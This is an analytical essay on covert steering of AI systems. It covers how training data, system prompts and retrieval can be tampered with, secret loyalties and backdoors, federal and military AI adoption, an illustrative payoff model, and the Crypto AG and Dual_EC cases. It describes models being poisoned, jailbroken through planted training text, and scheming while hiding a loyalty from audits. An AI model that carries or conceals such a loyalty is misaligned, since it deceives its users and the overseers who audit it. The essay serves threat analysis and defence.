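# Why influence over AI systems becomes more valuable as they take on more work, and who would seek it

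## What AI systems are trusted with, and who can shape them

Covertly steering an AI system means deliberately shaping its behaviour for someone's benefit without telling the people who rely on it. The person, company or state that benefits is the principal. A government might want a foreign ministry's research assistant to play down its troop movements. A manufacturer might want a shopping assistant to favour its products, and an executive might want their company's own model to treat them leniently. Software tampering and hidden persuasion are both old subjects, but interest in their combination has grown as organisations hand AI systems more work, on the argument that a system that does more is worth more to whoever secretly shapes it.

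Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than the explicit instructions that programmers write for ordinary software. Developers set these weights through training, in which the model processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Different people can shape the model at each stage.

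Developers begin by gathering billions of examples from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content, then train the model on the rest for weeks or months. This pre-training gives the model its general knowledge, including a sense of what people commonly write about a country, a company or a politician. Anyone who publishes on the web supplies a little of the material. The developer chooses what to keep, but nobody can read it all. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites experiments in which researchers altered models' behaviour with small amounts of planted data.

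Later training turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers show the model chosen examples of good answers, and they reward some outputs and penalise others until it mostly produces the kind they want. This training shapes the model's manners, its refusals and much of how it handles political questions. It takes a lot of human labour, so many people can influence it, including employees who write examples and scoring rules and contractors who rate answers. An owner can tell all of them what counts as a good answer.

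A finished product combines the model with other software. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, filters, web access and other features. One of the additions is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a user writes anything. Changing it requires only a text edit, with no training. The operator need not be the developer, since a company can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and write its own instructions.

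Many systems also look things up before they answer. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has an AI platform for its staff called GenAI.mil. In June 2026, it began connecting the platform to the data behind GAMECHANGER, its policy search engine. When an officer asks such a system what a regulation requires, the answer depends partly on which documents are in the collection and whether they are current. Whoever maintains the collection can therefore influence the answers without access to the model. If the system searches the open web, anyone with a website can influence them too.

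Developers keep fine-tuning models and updating the surrounding software after release, so a customer who tests a system in March may be using a somewhat different one in June. The supplier controls these changes when the model is closed, meaning that customers use it through the supplier's interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so a customer can freeze a version or retrain it, and a middleman can alter a copy before passing it on.

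These people differ in both access and authority. An owner can order a change at any stage, while an employee may be able to make the same change without the authority to do so. A customer usually controls only the system prompt and the documents, and an outsider can only publish material that a model might take in. None of them leaves an obvious mark in the weights, so a buyer who suspects such influence cannot simply inspect the model to find it. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, and most developers disclose little about how they train and test their most advanced ones.

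### Covert steering and its neighbours

Open influence is the shaping of an AI system by means its users can know about, such as a law, a contract or a published rule. It can be heavy-handed. A state that bans chatbots from discussing a massacre is censoring them, but the law is public, and users elsewhere can take it into account. Steering is covert when the people who rely on the system don't know about it. An unpublished system prompt isn't necessarily covert steering. Customers expect a bank's chatbot to recommend only the bank's own accounts, whether or not they can read its instructions. The same instruction would be covert steering in an assistant that its maker sells as impartial.

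Stealing an AI system is a different problem from steering one, though discussions of AI security often cover both. A thief who copies a model's weights gains a model, but the victim's copy keeps working as before. Security specialists class this as a confidentiality problem. Steering is a problem of integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Under this definition, a hacker violates integrity by changing a system without permission, and an owner who has permission can still violate it by making changes secretly. They argue that theft has received detailed treatment, in a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights, but that integrity has no equivalent.

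Some attacks on integrity aim only to make a rival's model slow or stupid. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and consider it fairly easy to catch with ordinary performance tests. They use "subversion" for attacks that make a model advance the attacker's interests. A crude form is a general political slant. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular condition is met, so a tester who never meets the condition sees a normal model.

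A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance one principal's interests. It can be limited to one topic or situation, or extend to anything the model is asked to do. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for the broad version, in which a model schemes on the principal's behalf without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future. Covert steering is broader than either use of the term, because it includes steering a model that has no loyalties, for example through a hidden line in a system prompt.

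Models can also misbehave without anyone intending it. They invent facts, write faulty code, and absorb the slant of the text they are trained on. A model that repeats the assumptions of its home country's newspapers may serve that country's government very well, even if nobody arranged it. Because accidental and deliberate bias can look identical from outside, evidence that a model favours someone is common, much more so than evidence that somebody made it do so.

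### Four kinds of work

How much someone can achieve by steering an AI system depends on the system's job and on what a person still does afterwards. A disability benefit claim shows how much this can vary.

| Job | What the AI system does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Summarises the rules and the medical file | Weighs the summary and rules on the claim |
| Drafting | Writes the decision letter | Edits and signs it |
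| Deciding | Produces the score that settles the claim | Hears appeals |
| Acting | Starts or stops the payment | Finds out afterwards, perhaps |

AI systems that take actions, and don't just answer and wait as a chatbot does, are usually called agents. Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools, and describes it as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting.

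The rows are less separate in practice than they appear. The *International AI Safety Report* describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A clerk who signs two hundred drafts a day without changing a word has handed the decision to the system, even if the official procedure assigns it to the clerk.

### What the US government has handed over

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, within the limits of what they can disclose. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank analysis, puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total above 2,100. FedScoop reported that NASA's list grew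 by about 2,260%, to 425 uses, and that growth accounts for roughly a fifth of the official increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall growth probably reflects both better reporting and new uses, along with NASA's jump.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts about half of the listed uses, 1,818, as deployed or piloted. The total is a poor guide to how much the government depends on AI, because an entry may be a chatbot for one office or a tool that sorts claims for a whole agency. The share of staff who use AI is a slightly better guide. Banerjee and Aarne cite Ernst & Young's figure that 64% of federal employees use it daily or several times a week.

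The inventory is more useful for separating advice from decisions. Agencies must flag a use as "high-impact" when the AI output is "the principal basis" for an outcome, and they flagged 445 uses, or 12.3%. Nine of the FBI's 50 uses carry the label, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Biden administration had used a broader test, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their flag between the two inventories, more than half of them on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include tools that triage threats at FBI field offices.

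The older test is better for studying covert steering, because someone who wanted to hide a threat would only need the system to rank it low, not close the case. The high-impact flag also does not guarantee much scrutiny, since more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures. Outside contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave any information about who built them.

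### The military

Banerjee and Aarne note that the potential value of Pentagon AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Most of the department's staff did not yet have AI tools. The department had 80,000 AI users when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and the platform had 1.5 million by June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

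The September figures for GenAI.mil do not quite agree. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. In the same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cited another senior official for a higher number in a single week. Mazol's total was at least three weeks old by then, which may fully explain the difference. Daily use matters more for dependence, and Mazol estimated that about half a million people, or one in six of the workforce, use generative AI "pretty much every day."

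Military staff use the platform mostly for drafting. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most of the military work is unclassified and document-heavy, in personnel, logistics and contracting. The models come from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Claude is not included, following a dispute between Anthropic and the department. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April, and the department plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

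Other military systems are more directly involved in decisions. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Because many teams can work at once, the rate alone does not show how carefully each target was checked, but it does limit the time each team has. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Commanders who once had several sources to compare may now have one.

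In October the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classifying a document restricts who may know what it contains. If the responsible officials rarely overrule the AI, it will in effect make those decisions rather than advise on them.

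### Companies, agents and infrastructure

Businesses delegate more completely than individuals do, at least among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, meaning the customer handed over the task instead of working through it with the model. On Claude.ai, the company's chat site, the share was about 50%. In a sample from that November, 45% of Claude conversations were hands-off and 52% were collaborative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

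Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI systems that take actions. It examined nearly a million individual actions by agents running on Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they cover one supplier's customers at a time when agents were less common. Claude also classified the actions, which is an awkward way to measure how well people supervise Claude.

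The study also found that people supervise an agent differently as they come to trust it. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. They had moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works well against obvious mistakes but less well against a change that somebody designed to look right. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67% of actions) than on simple ones (87%).

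Nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, which is also how AI reaches much critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a compromised coding agent whose flawed programs end up in banks, industrial control systems and military networks than about a chatbot in a power station's control room. The operators of those systems might never have chosen to use AI.

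## The argument, step by step, with numbers

The worry about coding agents is one case of a more general argument. Banerjee and Aarne introduce it with a story set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. In the story, Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions of dollars breaking into American software one system at a time, while defenders kept patching the holes. It then reaches much of the economy at once by tampering with a single popular coding agent, and researchers at the AI company don't find out for nine months.

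Kwon and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which covers secret loyalties to hostile states, AI company executives and other powerful actors. They note that AI systems already do work for soldiers, national laboratories and programmers, and argue that the more such work these systems take on, the more a malicious actor gains by covertly influencing them.

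Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations give AI systems more responsibilities, so whoever steers the systems influences more decisions.
2. Many organisations rely on the same few models, so one hidden change can reach decisions at all of them.
3. The payoff from making such a change therefore rises.
4. The larger payoff draws in well-resourced actors, who try to make the change.

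Every one of these steps needs a further premise, and some of the premises are much safer than others.

### From more responsibilities to a larger payoff

Handing a job to an AI system gives influence to whoever steers the system only if people act on its output without redoing the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. This result supports the premise for routine work, but it is weaker evidence about a briefing for a minister, which several officials may read closely because they know it matters.

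The reach of a single change depends on how many organisations share a model and how each of them uses it. A bank and a ministry may give the same model different instructions and documents, and a slant that appears in one product may vanish in the other. Customers can also buy from several suppliers. Banerjee argues in a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, that one principal is unlikely to get into every leading AI company at once. A government could therefore give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate when they disagree. But Banerjee also thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model to check it against.

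The payoff rises only if the principal can turn this reach into something it wants. Discussions of AI security tend to skip this premise because they start from the harm to victims. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, warns that compromised AI in critical infrastructure, finance or defence could cause large economic losses and weaken security. These harms are a good reason to protect the systems, but they don't necessarily benefit anyone else.

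Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, shows how wide the gap can be between what ordinary cybercriminals can access and what they earn. Criminals can easily steal bank passwords in bulk. But banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so a thief needs accomplices to send the money on in a form that no bank can reverse, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. The supply of accomplices limits how much thieves can steal, and stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned just $2.7 million from it.

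Covert steering also has bottlenecks. An intelligence service that has planted flaws in ten thousand programs still needs people to exploit them, and a slanted summary has no effect on a decision a minister has already made.

### From a larger payoff to an attempt

Covert steering could become more valuable without more people attempting it, because their decision also depends on whether they can do it, what it costs, what else they could do with the money, and what happens if someone finds out.

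Banerjee and Aarne are sometimes quick to infer a motive for seeking influence over AI from the value of that influence. They write that if North Korea learned the US government was using AI agents to speed up its bureaucracy, it would have a strong incentive to put a backdoor in them. Elsewhere they are more careful, conceding that attacks meant only to degrade American models were unlikely at the time of writing, because AI was not yet essential to weapons development and the US and China were not in an urgent race.

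Banerjee and Aarne also leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main suspects. They describe one way criminals could profit, which is to buy shares and then bias the models that investors consult in favour of those shares. But nobody can predict how far such models sway actual trades, regulators watch for unusual trading, and ransomware brings in more money for less effort. Other actors may also have better alternatives. A spy service that already reads a ministry's email may gain little by steering the ministry's research assistant as well. Banerjee and Aarne put states at the top of their list because, they argue, states have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations. They rate company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try.

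Researchers disagree about whether such attempts would work. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits based only on a model's answers fail to detect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nobody has shown tampering to be feasible in practice, and notes that some researchers expect security measures to be enough. The two positions are compatible because a researcher in a laboratory fully controls the model and its training, while an outside attacker controls neither.

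An outsider's attempt can be very cheap. Banerjee and Aarne cite a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text online that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safety rules. They call such attempts "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether a developer keeps the material or what a model learns from it. Insiders can expect more reliable results but risk prison.

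Banerjee's essay gives three conditions that must hold at once for the most ambitious version, a secret loyalty that could do catastrophic harm. Training has to produce the loyalty the principal intended, the AI has to be able to hide it, and the AI has to be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee considers the first condition met or nearly met, and is least sure about the second.

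### A payoff model

Fiction like the 2028 story shows that a scheme could succeed, but not that it would be worth trying. Large-scale attacks have to make money on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives an example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

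A simple payoff model makes it possible to work out that average for covert steering. The model is this text's own illustration, and it uses invented numbers. Suppose a maker of office equipment secretly arranges for a purchasing assistant, which many companies use, to favour its products. The calculation needs seven quantities:

- N is the number of decisions steered each year.
- g is what each steered decision is worth to the principal.
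- h is the exposure rate, the chance that any one steered decision leads to discovery.
- T is the number of years the AI system stays in use.
- C is the fixed cost of arranging the steering.
- a is the chance that investigators trace a discovery to the principal.
- L is what the principal loses if they do.

Discovery ends the scheme everywhere. After n steered decisions, the chance that nobody has noticed is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, which for a small h is very close to e^(−hn). The next decision earns g only if the secret has lasted that long. Adding up these shrinking amounts over all NT decisions gives the expected gain:

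(g/h) × (1 − e^(−hNT))

The part in the second bracket is the chance that someone discovers the scheme before the system goes out of use. Multiplying it by aL gives the expected penalty. Subtracting the penalty and the fixed cost leaves the net result:

(g/h − aL) × (1 − e^(−hNT)) − C

Suppose each steered purchase brings the manufacturer $100 and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovery. The assistant stays in use for one year, the arrangement costs $2 million, and investigators have an even chance of tracing it. If they succeed, fines and lost business cost the manufacturer $4 million.

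| Steered decisions a year | Chance of discovery | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | $0.95 million | $0.19 million | −$1.24 million |
| 100,000 | 63% | $6.32 million | $1.26 million | +$3.06 million |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | $10.00 million | $2.00 million | +$6.00 million |

The scheme breaks even at about 29,000 decisions a year, and below that the manufacturer would lose money by steering the assistant. If the assistant became popular enough to pass that number, the manufacturer would have a reason to steer it, even with no change in its skills or scruples. To this extent, the model supports the argument that wider use of AI attracts people who would not otherwise have tried to influence it.

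### Why volume stops helping

The expected gain can never exceed g/h, which is $10 million here. On average, discovery comes after about 100,000 steered decisions, which bring in $10 million at $100 each. With a busier assistant, the manufacturer only reaches that amount sooner. At a million decisions a year, discovery takes a little over five weeks on average, and at ten million it takes less than four days. Going from one million to ten million decisions a year adds less than $400 to the net result.

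The real ceiling may be lower, because the calculation assumes that the exposure rate stays the same however many people use the assistant. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and alert defenders everywhere. A purchasing assistant with a million customers has more people who might compare experiences, and probably more journalists and competitors testing it.

This weakens the step from "one model serves many institutions" to "the payoff rises". Sharing a model lets the principal spread a fixed cost over more decisions, which matters a great deal when the numbers are small. But it also lets one suspicious customer end the scheme at every institution. A count of users, such as GenAI.mil's 1.7 million, is therefore weak evidence of how tempting a target is.

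### Why important decisions matter more

The ceiling itself rises when each decision is worth more. If each steered purchase were worth $1,000, the ceiling would be $100 million, and just 10,000 purchases a year would net the manufacturer $7.3 million, more than it could make from any number of $100 purchases. The chance of discovery would be under 10%. The argument is therefore strongest when AI systems move from minor tasks to consequential ones, even if the number of tasks doesn't grow.

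A principal can get the same benefit by steering only some purchases. Suppose the assistant handles a million purchases a year, of which 10,000 are large contracts worth $5,000 each to the manufacturer and the rest are worth about $50 each. Steering all of them makes discovery almost certain and nets about $6 million, as before, while steering only the large contracts nets about $45 million.

Customers probably check large contracts more carefully. If the exposure rate on those contracts were ten times higher, steering them alone would still net about $28 million. If it were a hundred times higher, the figure would drop to about $1 million and the advantage of being selective would disappear. A principal would therefore gain most from steering decisions that are valuable relative to the scrutiny they get, which aren't always the most valuable ones.

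Acting selectively also requires an AI system that can tell which decisions matter. A backdoor is enough if the principal knows beforehand what the important cases will look like. Otherwise the AI system has to judge, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* puts it, whether acting would be prudent given the risk of detection, and such a system is much harder to build.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out a related problem for states that have secret access to a rival's computers. Using the access may reveal it, but the rival may also fix the weakness while the state waits. Axelrod and Iliev call the chance that the access survives a year in which the state uses it "Stealth", and the chance that it survives a year in which the state doesn't "Persistence". Each year the state sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the access.

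In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets each year's stakes at between 1 and 6, a gain next year is worth 90% of a gain today, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If the resource has only a 10% chance of lasting a year unused, the state does best to use it at once, even on a roll of 1. If it would last forever unused, the state does best to wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting is even more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest, which they consider typical of international affairs. They compare the problem to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. Criminals who sell stolen card details face much the same stakes every day, so they have no reason to wait.

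On this reasoning, a state that had secretly altered a rival's AI systems might let them behave normally for years and use them only in a crisis. Anyone looking for signs of steering in everyday answers would then find nothing. But the state could wait too long, because developers replace their models often and, as Banerjee points out, later training may remove a planted loyalty. Unless the influence passed to later models, the state might find in a crisis that the altered system had been retired.

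### When no volume is enough

In the original example, each steered purchase earns $100 and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an expected $2 million penalty, which comes to $20, so the purchase is worth steering. If L rose from $4 million to $20 million, the expected penalty per purchase would rise to $100 and cancel the gain. In general, once aL is at least as large as g/h, steering is not profitable at any volume, even if arranging it costs nothing. With the $2 million fixed cost included, the manufacturer's scheme already fails at every volume once L reaches $16 million.

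In this example, better detection reduces the manufacturer's net result more than heavier penalties do. At very high volume, doubling L cuts the net result from $6 million to $4 million, while doubling the exposure rate cuts it to $1 million, because the manufacturer loses half its income and also faces the penalty sooner. The balance would be different for a principal with more to lose. The values of a and L are very different for an employee whom prosecutors can charge and a foreign government that can deny involvement, so an AI system that is a foolish target for the employee may be an attractive one for the government.

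### What the calculation leaves out

The payoff model has only one principal. If two manufacturers steer the same assistant, their efforts may partly cancel out, and each has a reason to expose the other. But competition can also encourage tampering, because a government that expects a rival to tamper with a widely used AI system may do so first, even if it would have preferred that nobody did.

Many of the gains and losses have no obvious price either. A government might value a few days' warning of an invasion more than any sum in the table, and might care just as much about losing an alliance if its ally discovered the tampering. When g and L are both very large and very uncertain, the formula still shows which quantities matter, but it can't be used to decide whether the scheme is worthwhile.

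Finally, the calculation uses the true exposure rate, but people act on the rate they believe to be true. Suppose the manufacturer would lose $30 million if investigators traced the scheme to it, and wrongly believes that each purchase has a one in a million chance of leading to discovery. At a million purchases a year, it would expect to make about $52 million. At the true rate of 1 in 100,000, it should expect to lose $7 million.

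## Crypto AG: the cipher company secretly owned by two intelligence services

The payoff model uses invented numbers, but there are detailed records of a real scheme to control a product that governments relied on. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that encrypted messages for diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. They weakened the machines so that American and German codebreakers could read customers' messages.

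Most of the details come from an internal CIA history, finished in 2004, and a German oral history from 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both, and published their findings with the Swiss broadcaster SRF in February 2020 (the Post's account is Miller 2020, *The intelligence coup of the century*). The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) then held an inquiry. It accepted the CIA history as authentic but found errors in what it says about Switzerland (GPDel 2020, *Fall Crypto AG*). The people who ran the operation also wrote its history, so the documents are better evidence of what happened inside the company than of how much good the operation did.

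### From a handshake to ownership

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, made a fortune selling cipher machines to the US Army during the Second World War. By the early 1950s he was designing models that American codebreakers struggled to read. In 1951 he came to an understanding with William Friedman, an American codebreaker and old friend, that he would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved and older, weaker ones to everyone else. American officials argued about the terms for years, but Hagelin kept to them. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid him for it.

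Until then, the Americans had only kept good machines away from certain buyers. In the 1960s customers began to want electronic machines, which Hagelin's engineers had little idea how to build. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, designed the inner workings of the company's first electronic model. Its output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Governments were eager to buy the new machines, which seemed much better than the old mechanical ones, but the NSA could read their messages more easily.

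Hagelin was nearly 80 by then, and the CIA worried that he would die or sell to someone else. The CIA and the BND jointly bought the company in June 1970. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by Dutch specialists in cipher machines, puts it at 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million. At the 1970 rate of about 4.3 francs to the dollar, that sum was worth roughly $5.8 million, so Miller's figure is probably right. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners' identities, and only one member of the company's board knew that the CIA was involved.

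In September 1993, the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. GPDel dates the German exit to the end of that year, while Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The end of American involvement is less certain, because the CIA history stops in the mid-1990s. Miller, citing current and former officials, reports that the CIA stayed until 2018, when the owners broke up the company and sold its assets.

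The number of victims is uncertain too. More than 120 countries used the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, but the files list only about 62 customers. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) describes espionage against more than 100 nations. But some buyers received secure machines, because the company always made at least two versions. The partners often quarrelled over who should get the secure ones. The Americans wanted to sell weakened machines to almost any buyer, including NATO allies such as Italy, Greece, Spain and Turkey.

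### What the owners gained

At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG's machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected it had ties to the West, but American analysts could still learn about both countries by reading the messages of governments that dealt with them.

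The machines were most useful in crises. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA monitored messages between Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Cairo. After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter often called NSA director Bobby Ray Inman to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to American proposals. Inman said the agency could answer about 85% of the time. In 1982 the United States passed intelligence on Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. In 1989 the Vatican's messages revealed that Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega was hiding in its embassy. During the Iran-Iraq War, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic.

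The documents contain much less about what this knowledge achieved, and no details of what Britain received in 1982. Iran held the hostages for 444 days even though Carter's officials could follow its deliberations. The owners also depended on customers to use the machines. After a large sale to Nigeria produced no intelligence for two years, someone the company sent to investigate found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

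For years the scheme paid for itself. Sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two services split the profits. The purchase price was therefore a poor measure of what the scheme cost. The NSA still had to pay to intercept the messages and maintain the computers to break them, and from the mid-1990s the company survived only on American money.

The need for secrecy also limited how the owners could use the intelligence. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a Berlin disco in 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing in some detail messages between Tripoli and Libya's embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines and began to worry about its own. Some customers were running assassination campaigns and committing atrocities, and Miller raises the possibility that American officials sometimes kept quiet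 about these crimes to preserve their access, a subject largely missing from the histories.

### What nearly exposed it

The company's engineers came closest to the secret because their job was to make the machines secure. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed a very strong algorithm, which went into 50 machines before managers noticed. They sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

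The owners then recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, as the company's scientific adviser. He met secretly with American and German codebreakers and brought back designs that his colleagues lacked the standing to challenge. The owners wanted weaknesses that ordinary tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them.

A Swiss investigation had already run into this difficulty. In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and were weakening the machines it exported. It took army specialists until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits didn't match its manual, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

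The worst crisis began in 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen. Bühler did not know that the CIA and the BND owned the company. Iran released him after nine months in return for $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied because the CIA refused to pay a ransom. The company dismissed him a few months later, and he took his suspicions to the Swiss press.

The federal police questioned Bühler and 20 others in 1994, but closed the case the next year without establishing who owned the company. GPDel found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known who owned it since autumn 1993, yet the service told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto AG. Bühler died in 2018 without learning the full story, according to Crypto Museum's *The Hans Bühler Affair*.

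At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. The affair also ended the partnership, because German officials feared an outcry in Europe if their role became public. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) notes that German intelligence chiefs had repeatedly expressed moral qualms before this but carried on. Both owners faced the same chance of exposure, but the Germans thought they had more to lose. In the payoff model, discovery ends a scheme everywhere. Here, public suspicion drove away some customers and one owner, while the other owner continued for about 25 more years.

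### Why customers kept buying

After the Falklands War, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised, so Widman flew to Buenos Aires. He told officials that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that their main Crypto AG machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company, and Iran resumed its orders almost immediately after releasing Bühler. The company also bribed officials and spread rumours about its competitors.

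Changing supplier was expensive and might not have helped. Dobson writes that the BND controlled several German makers of encryption equipment, and after 1993 the CIA secretly bought a second company and supported a third. According to a 2007 Swiss defence ministry fact sheet, many manufacturers deliberately built weaknesses into equipment for certain customers at the urging of the United States and some of its allies. Officials, especially in poorer countries, often never got round to replacing the old machines.

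Customers may also have trusted the machines because other governments used them. Andreas Linde, who bought Crypto AG's international operations in 2018, had heard the rumours but dismissed them, partly because so many governments were still customers and he assumed they had tested the machines thoroughly. If each government reasoned the same way, a long list of clients would be weak evidence that anyone had checked.

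### What followed disclosure

The governments whose messages the CIA had read hardly protested when the operation became public in 2020. Swissinfo suggests that they kept quiet because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. The United States refused to comment and suffered no obvious penalty. The German officials who left the operation in 1993 may have overestimated the danger of exposure, although it would probably have done more damage while the operation was running than it did two years after it ended.

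Switzerland faced more trouble than either owner. Its government suspended export licences for the successor companies, and officials filed a criminal complaint over past exports. GPDel considered both steps poorly justified. It also concluded that Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto AG's actions because the Swiss intelligence service had taken part.

### When hidden access changes hands

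From 1993 the Swiss intelligence service collected technical details of the weakened machines so that it could break their encryption itself, and it later did so with American consent. A member of the inquiry told Swissinfo that this had helped Switzerland during a hostage dispute with Libya. Soviet-bloc services also tried to obtain Crypto AG machines through middlemen in 1988. Although the CIA and BND could choose who received weakened machines, they couldn't ensure that only they would be able to exploit the weakness.

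A later case from computer security was more damaging. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In the mid-2000s the US standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC, a method of generating them that used fixed constants whose origin NIST did not explain. Researchers soon pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret, which would let them predict the generator's output after seeing a little of it.

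Suspicion fell on the NSA, which had promoted the method. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards, and NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the leak as confirmation that the NSA planted the weakness, while *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) calls it alleged. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) recounts that the NSA's research director called the agency's failure to drop its support for the method "regrettable", without admitting that the agency had planted the weakness.

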